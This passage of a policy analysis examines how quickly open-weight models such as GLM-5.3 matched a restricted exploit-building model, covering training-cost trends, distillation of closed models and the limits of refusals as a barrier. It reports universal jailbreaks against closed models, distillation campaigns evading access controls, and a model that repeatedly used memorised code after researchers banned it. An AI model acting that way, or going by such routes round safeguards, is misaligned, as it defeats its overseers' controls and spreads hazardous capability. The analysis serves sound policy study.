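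The 80 per cent figure applies only to this separate test, not to the three completed attack scenarios or Anthropic's results. Using remembered code broke no rules in the test, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 is unusually weak. But when the researchers explicitly banned the practice in other tests, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Memory could also help on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that the browser's developers have already patched. GLM-5.3 had more opportunity to benefit because the benchmark appeared after Mythos Preview and before GLM-5.3.

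Anthropic's trials with human researchers are better evidence of what the model can do on real software. Kumari describes one session in which GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for a day, and the researcher spent less than an hour on it. Memorization cannot easily explain this result, since the flaws were new. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, for about $20 in fees. But these were a few sessions run by experts who knew what to ask for, and they provide no success rate to compare with Mythos Preview's.

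Two models could also have the same success rate on a benchmark but differ in how reliably their exploits work. For one flaw in Chrome's engine, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues explain that reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try. It is not known whether GLM-5.3's exploits are as reliable as Mythos Preview's.

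### How much weight one case can bear

Both developers had reasons to stress how close the models were. Anthropic sells closed models and, Tom's Hardware notes, was considering a stock market listing. A dangerous open-weight rival strengthens its argument for controlled access, and it used the findings to call for governments to test such models independently. For Z.ai, which was already listed in Hong Kong, a comparison with Mythos was good publicity. KrASIA reports that its shares rose more than 2,000 per cent between January and late June, as an earlier model drew attention for approaching American ones.

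Each company also published results that went against its own interests. Anthropic told potential customers that a downloadable model had nearly equalled one it had considered too dangerous to sell, and Z.ai reported that its model lost by wide margins on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. CAISI has no model to sell, although it is part of a government that competes with China. Its four-month estimate agrees with Anthropic's assessment, and Anthropic said the two sets of findings broadly matched. This agreement makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it is little evidence of how the models would perform in long attacks on defended networks.

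Z.ai's own figures came out two weeks before the weights. CAISI's assessment followed about three weeks after release, and Anthropic's about a month after. Defenders who waited for outside confirmation would have learned that the capability was no longer restricted only after attackers could download the model.

143 days is a reasonable measure of how long the restriction lasted for building exploits against known flaws in one major browser. AISI had warned that its lag of 4 to 7 months might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, but a later model made the same jump on this benchmark within that range. The earlier range for the hardest exploits, seven months or more, should therefore start at about five months. The evidence from ExploitGym and Irregular gives no reason to lower the range for broader exploit work or long attacks.

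A single case cannot show how often an open-weight model will soon match a restricted capability. People study this restriction partly because a follower appeared so quickly, and capabilities that nobody has matched attract less attention. One example is Mythos 5, which GLM-5.3 had not caught up with in August.

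## How fast the cost of training falls

Z.ai took 143 days to publish a model that came close to Mythos Preview on some tests. How many others can follow depends on the cost of training, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

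### Where the savings come from

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. The largest known saving came when developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models still use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured to that change, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computation. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

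Cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that gain at about 1.3-fold a year, well below the usual estimates of gains from better algorithms.

Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training text. Developers now filter it carefully, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about.

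Followers can cut their training costs by using methods that others have published. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that advances at the leading companies now spread mostly through leaks, parallel work and researchers changing jobs. Secrecy has limits, because every rival learns from a model's release that the ability is achievable.

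### From a rate to a date

If a training run costs *C*(0) today and the cost falls *g*-fold every year, then after *t* years it costs

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *gᵗ*

A group with a budget *B* can therefore afford the run after

*t* = ln(*C*(0) / *B*) / ln *g*

years. For a run that costs $100 million and a group with $1 million, the cost has to fall 100-fold. At threefold a year that takes 4.2 years. The trouble is that estimates of *g* differ enormously.

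The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded up to threefold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The study covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but not post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks.

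Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, arrived at sixfold. They gave each model a single capability score *C*, fitted to results on 38 benchmarks, and related it to the computation *F* used in training:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating *k* required models that differed in size but shared the same training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year (*e* to the power 0.297/0.168). This estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and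 the full range of uncertainty runs from 1-fold, meaning no reduction, to 50-fold.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least training computation. The median fall in the computation needed was 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose was about 60-fold.

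The fitted line for a score of 45 raises that average a lot. The first model in the data to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used a vast amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less, according to the estimates MIRI used. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. The line falls 30,000-fold a year, and it stays implausibly steep even without Grok 3. Leaving out the whole line lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold.

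### Which rate to use

The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of computation in the final training run. MIRI included them because followers do learn from existing models. MIRI's choice is better for judging an access restriction, because what matters is how cheaply a follower can reach an ability that another developer already has. But part of the fall in cost that MIRI estimates comes from copying, which the leader may be able to obstruct.

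Some of the measured fall is probably not real. Newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but moves some of the cost from training to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of algorithmic progress, based on the falling price of running open-weight models: 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

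The people who made these estimates differ less in their forecasts than in their headline numbers. MIRI's author expected a 20-fold annual fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. A critic called the method unreliable but, taking the post's data at face value, forecast a fall of about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Tenfold is a sensible middle value for a capable follower, with 3 and 25 as the low and high cases.

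| Fall per year | Source | What it covers | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | Cheapest models at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
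| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | The same models | 1.1 years |

These rates describe the fall in computation needed, so falling chip prices would shorten the times further. If chip prices fell 1.3-fold a year, the 4.2 years would drop to 3.4, but the time at the 60-fold rate would barely change. The $1 million also covers only the final run, not failed experiments or staff who know how to train a large model. A criminal group would have trouble hiring such staff.

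### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

In Pilz and colleagues' model, greater efficiency gives more people access to existing capabilities and lets the biggest spender reach new ones first. Evidence from 2025 supports the first claim. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly a tenth of the computation to train and did better on the benchmarks, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers.

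The performance half fits the record as well. Mythos Preview's hacking ability appeared first at a company with one of the largest budgets, and by the time GLM-5.3 approached it, Anthropic had Mythos 5. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the leaders' progress depends on spending. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better algorithms and data would have delivered about 0.3 points of that without more computation. A follower that shared all those improvements but never increased its computation would therefore have slipped a further five or six months behind each year, though the paper's range for the 0.3 allows anything from one month to ten. Yet Epoch AI has found that the lag in general ability has averaged only three to four months since 2023. Followers must have increased their computing budgets too, or found savings, such as distillation, that don't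 show up in data on the leaders' models.

Over 143 days, the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of 1.5 at the threefold rate and by a factor of 5 at the 60-fold rate. If the original cost $100 million, an equally skilled follower starting from scratch would still need between $20 million and $65 million. The first developer to end a restriction within months by publishing an equivalent is therefore likely to be a well-funded company. Falling costs mainly determine how many others could do the same in the following years, and whether persuading one or two companies to hold back would still achieve anything.

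Small developers may gain less from a new method than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the biggest improvements save more computation when the training run is larger. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, the total gain from algorithms could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a decade. However, the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its figures for large runs rely on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. If so, leading developers will also tend to find the biggest improvements first.

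### A month of post-training

Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to about a month of further post-training on the same base model (the model that pre-training produces). If that is right, the formula overstates the cost of the last step, because it includes the cost of a whole training run from scratch, while a developer that already has a strong base model pays only for the extra training. MIRI's author believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much computation as pre-training for the great majority of models up to 2025, though the share may have grown since.

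Rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of total computation would probably treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, since one more month of post-training adds little to the total. Only a test of what the models can do would reveal the difference in hacking ability.

A fixed threshold also misses more models as time passes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 21.5 on the index MIRI used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scores 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A 10²⁵ FLOP threshold set to cover GPT-4 would therefore have missed a much stronger model two and a half years later. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year, and would soon be supervising a great many developers. Even then, the threshold would miss some specialised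 models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

Thresholds are still useful for spotting a danger when it first appears. Pilz and colleagues expect most new dangerous abilities to emerge in the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Supervising those companies gives a government early warning but does not stop these abilities from spreading later.

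### Bigger budgets and scarcer chips

Rising spending by the leading developers works against the fall in cost, because each new capability starts from a higher price. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If costs fall threefold a year, every tripling of the original price adds a year before a group with a fixed budget can afford the same run. If costs fall 16-fold a year, it adds about five months.

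Chips have also become more expensive to rent. An hour on Nvidia's B300 chip cost $4.55 in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The price then fell to $7.19, still 58 per cent more than a year earlier. For a developer renting that chip, a threefold improvement in algorithms over the year would have cut the cost of a training run by a factor of only 1.9.

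Chinese developers face a further shortage of advanced AI chips. The United States has banned exports of these chips to China since 2022, with some exceptions since December 2025, and many Chinese developers have responded by renting chips in other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres abroad to obtain a licence before they provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. An S&P analyst says in Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* that the threshold is roughly one megawatt of electrical capacity, so the rule covers most data centres. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and US officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay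 flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The effect will depend on how much computing power each developer rents overseas. The investment bank Natixis cites an estimate that overseas rental makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 (The Business Times, *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). A developer that lost 23 per cent of its training computation could make up the loss with about three months of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or six weeks at the tenfold rate. Making up a loss of half would take between three and a half and eight months. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on foreign data centres more than other Chinese developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

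Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source blames this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences against distillation will mostly slow post-training and intermediate releases, while the chip rule will hit the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. The chip rule therefore affects a follow-up built on an existing base, like GLM-5.3,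 less than a new flagship.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if distillation becomes harder, up from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September. The article names no forecaster and shows no calculation for the nine-month figure. It cites the Reuters and Bloomberg reports, which are evidence of delayed models and unused data centres but don't measure the lag.

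Nine months is still plausible. The lag grows between releases, so if one developer publishes at regular intervals, the average lag is the lag on release day plus half the interval. If Moonshot were the only developer publishing, and each of its models arrived four months behind, releasing every twelve months instead of every six would raise the average from seven months to ten. Several developers publishing at different times would keep the average lower.

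Chinese developers may also find ways to use less computation. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Until there are results, nine months is better treated as a possible outcome for general ability than as the new average when estimating how long a restriction will last.

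## Copying a closed model through its outputs

Post-training, such as the month of it that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, needs examples, and a developer can take them from a rival's model. In this process, called distillation, the developer trains its own model (the student) on the answers of the rival's model (the teacher), and doesn't need the teacher's weights.

### How distillation works

The developer sends the teacher prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming tasks, and stores the answers. It then filters out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

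*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026 carried by The Straits Times, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *yₙ*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

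−[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *q*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)]

where *q* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write the same answer.

The method that gave distillation its name, published in 2015, trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a rival cannot do this through a commercial service, because the service does not reveal all of those probabilities. The rival sees the words the teacher produces but not how likely the alternatives were, so the student needs more examples to learn the same thing. The rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's work, or to write practice tasks for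 reinforcement learning, in which the student improves by trial and error.

### Why it is cheap, and what it misses

Copying a model is cheap because the original model's developer has already paid for the research and training. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The copier can reuse every answer and needs fewer scarce chips of its own, but obtaining the answers still costs money. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three US agencies dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

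AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The Straits Times notes that distilling another company's model is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

A student model usually performs worse than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. The gap can look much smaller on an easier test. On MATH, even the smallest of these models scored 83.9 per cent, against R1's 97.3.

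Even a large student model learns only how the teacher responded to the chosen prompts, and may fail on others. Lambert adds that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, for which the student has to generate its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computation, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Training on some teachers' outputs also makes a student worse.

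A distilled model occasionally outperforms the model it was distilled from. Lambert thinks this happened inside Anthropic, when a Claude Sonnet model distilled from the larger Opus became the company's best. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

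### Anthropic's allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
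| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the developers got access through resellers. It identified the developers from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

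These details make the accusation more believable, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the post does not include the underlying records. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the post to argue for US controls on chip exports.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune the next day, included no reply from any of the three companies. According to VOA, Moonshot later denied that distillation was behind the gains in Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's design. Kimi K3 was released in July, and the denial did not address the 3.4 million exchanges. OpenAI has separately said that it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

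The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation in September. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the total alleged in February. Two days before the accusation, the US government published an advisory on the same practice. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns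 Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data.

Help Net Security reports the advisory's claim that, by mid-2026, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Neither was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to vetted defenders, so Z.ai probably could not collect many examples of the exploit-building that GLM-5.3 later came close to matching. It could still have copied the general programming and reasoning skills that exploit-building depends on. Restricting a model therefore seems to protect it from direct copying, but not perfectly, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

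### How many months distillation saves

In 2026 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said he had seen no good analysis of how much distillation shortens the lag. There still seems to be no analysis that gives a tested answer in months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* comes closest, but it estimates the saving in computation rather than time.

Epoch AI considers how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. It argues that new algorithms and published ideas help the leaders about as much as they help these developers, whose most promising advantage is therefore distillation. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computation needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but not tenfold.

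There is little evidence for that guess. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 saved several times the pre-training computation on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and orders of magnitude on MATH. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. A reduction in tokens or parameters does not necessarily mean an equal reduction in computation.

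A rough conversion into months is still possible. If distillation cuts the computation needed by a factor *s*, and other improvements cut it *g*-fold a year, a follower with a fixed budget that could not distil would have to wait an extra

12 × ln *s* / ln *g*

months. The sixfold annual rate from Ho and colleagues suits this purpose because they excluded distilled models. At that rate, a twofold saving is worth 4.6 months and a threefold saving 7.4. If the follower also doubled its computing budget every year, the figures would fall to 3.3 and 5.3 months.

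The formula assumes that computation is a follower's only constraint. If the follower is waiting for engineers or for reinforcement learning to finish, the saving is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data gives reasoning a useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he adds that Chinese developers cannot afford to use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, and would not gain much if they could.

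A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The think tank CNAS (2026) says Chinese developers can also benefit indirectly, because once one of them has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can freely distil from that model. Counts of traffic to American companies don't include this indirect distillation.

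A reasonable guess is that copying a closed model's outputs saves a follower three to seven months on abilities it can query freely, with a real chance that the true figure is lower. Copying should save less time on a restricted ability, because the follower can copy only related skills.

### Whether defences slow followers

AI companies try to limit how much output a copier can collect and how useful that output is. Hiding the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer, withholds steps that are especially valuable for training. Detection systems look for many accounts acting together, since each request may look innocent on its own. Identity checks make false accounts harder to open. The US agencies also want providers to share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US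 Models*.

All this can get in the way of honest customers. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate in April, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that its new defences had cut the amount of data copiers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to reasoning tokens, and Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and claims a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic also said that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

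Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic for these defences, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including those from legitimate users.

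Cutting the number of tokens a copier can collect by 99 per cent rather than 90 could matter a great deal. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would have left it 10 billion, which is more than enough to distil R1, since 4 billion will do. A 99 per cent cut would have left only 1 billion. The comparison is rough because the 100 billion includes more than reasoning. A copier can also switch to a less protected model or keep using answers it has already collected.

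There is little direct evidence that followers have slowed down. The defences may have contributed to the delay to GLM-5.5, as The Business Times reported, but Z.ai was also facing new limits on its computing power. The latest lag estimates are for GLM-5.3, which came out before Anthropic announced its October defences. The lag of open-weight models trained from now on will be a better test. Until those results arrive, it is reasonable to add zero to three months to the expected lag for a restricted capability.

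### Washington's response

In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) described the memorandum as an effort to keep access to advanced AI and competition over it in line with American interests.

In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the US government had nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The White House held back to avoid escalating tensions with China. As the title indicates, the grounds were DeepSeek's alleged military and intelligence work, not distillation.

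American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to such theft.

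The September advisory gave companies advice on defending themselves but imposed no penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action and no comprehensive federal policy on distillation by mid-October. By 18 November the government had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation, though officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The chip rule that took effect the next day applies whether or not a developer distils. On 3 December, VOA described that rule and the American companies' own defences as the two pressures on Chinese developers, and mentioned no sanctions over distillation.

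## Whether a teacher's refusals keep hazardous knowledge from its students

Closed models refuse many hazardous requests, which gives some reason to hope that distillation won't pass on hazardous knowledge. By this argument, if the teacher declines every hazardous question, its outputs contain no hazardous answers for a student to learn. A follower would get a better programmer or chemist, but no help with breaking into computers or making poisons.

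A teacher's refusals keep hazardous knowledge from its student only if the teacher refuses every hazardous request, the student starts with no hazardous knowledge of its own, and the teacher's harmless answers don't build skills useful for harm.

### Where the argument holds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student model picks up an ability that its teacher has been trained not to show. They trained a small language model, the teacher, on English and Korean text, then used unlearning, further training meant to remove an ability, until it did badly at Korean. They then trained a student, starting from random weights, to match all of the teacher's output probabilities, which a commercial service hides. The student learned English but not Korean. When the researchers later trained it on Korean, it learned much more slowly than the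 teacher relearned it, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean.

The result was different when the student had already learned Korean. The researchers trained a copy of the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never been trained on the language. The copy imitated that model almost perfectly but relearned Korean quickly, so imitation had suppressed its knowledge of Korean without removing it.

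In practice, followers start with a student model that already has a great deal of knowledge. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on an existing base model. Such models were trained on much of the public web, including any hazardous material their developers left in. A teacher's refusals neither add to that knowledge nor remove it.

Some teachers also refuse less reliably than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. A copier can choose the most permissive teacher that is capable enough, so one company's strict refusals protect only the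 abilities that its competitors' models lack.

### Students don't inherit refusals

Most of the evidence suggests that a student does not copy the teacher's habit of refusing along with its skills. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a paper from September 2026, found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though they had been good at refusing beforehand.

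Even training students directly on a safe teacher's refusals can make them less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), this happened to students trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1 per cent of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation magnified this small weakness.

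A developer can deliberately pass a teacher's refusals on to its student. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher that refuses almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learns to be safe without refusing the harmless ones. Some traits also pass by accident. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated training data. But those traits are behaviors, so the effect is no reason to think that hazardous facts leak through unrelated text.

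The US agencies say that Z.ai distilled Claude Opus 4.8, yet its GLM-5.2 refused far less than Claude models do. According to The Next Web, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. The amount of Claude data that went into GLM-5.2 is unknown, so the comparison cannot show that distillation caused the difference. Inherited refusals would offer little protection in an open-weight model anyway, because users can remove them.

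### Facts, reasoning and long tasks

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the student lacks. It may lack facts, the reasoning skill to work out what it hasn't been told, or the ability to carry out long tasks that require planning, noticing mistakes and trying again over many hours.

A refusal can withhold a fact, which helps most when the fact is rare or the teacher discovered it. Reasoning and persistence are much harder to withhold, because they are what AI companies sell. A model that solves harmless problems well shows its reasoning in every answer, and the campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted reasoning, coding and tool use.

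Synthesis chemistry depends heavily on facts, and a model without a laboratory can't easily work out missing ones by trial and error. Even so, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on safeguarded models' outputs closed about 40 per cent of the gap in hazardous chemistry between it and an unrestricted frontier model. Refusals were at best a partial barrier. A higher test score does not mean that a user could do the work in a laboratory, which also takes practical skill and equipment.

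Vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software, relies more on skill. It requires close reading of code, guesses about how a program might misbehave and a lot of testing, as ordinary debugging does. A computer can quickly check whether an exploit works, so a student can practise through reinforcement learning without any hazardous answers from its teacher. This makes the teacher's refusals a weak barrier. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits after about a month of extra post-training, even though Z.ai probably had little chance to copy Mythos Preview directly.

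Biology may be moving in the same direction. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a prediction used in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. If general reasoning can replace specialised knowledge, withholding that knowledge from a model does less to limit what it can do.

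### Removing hazardous text before training

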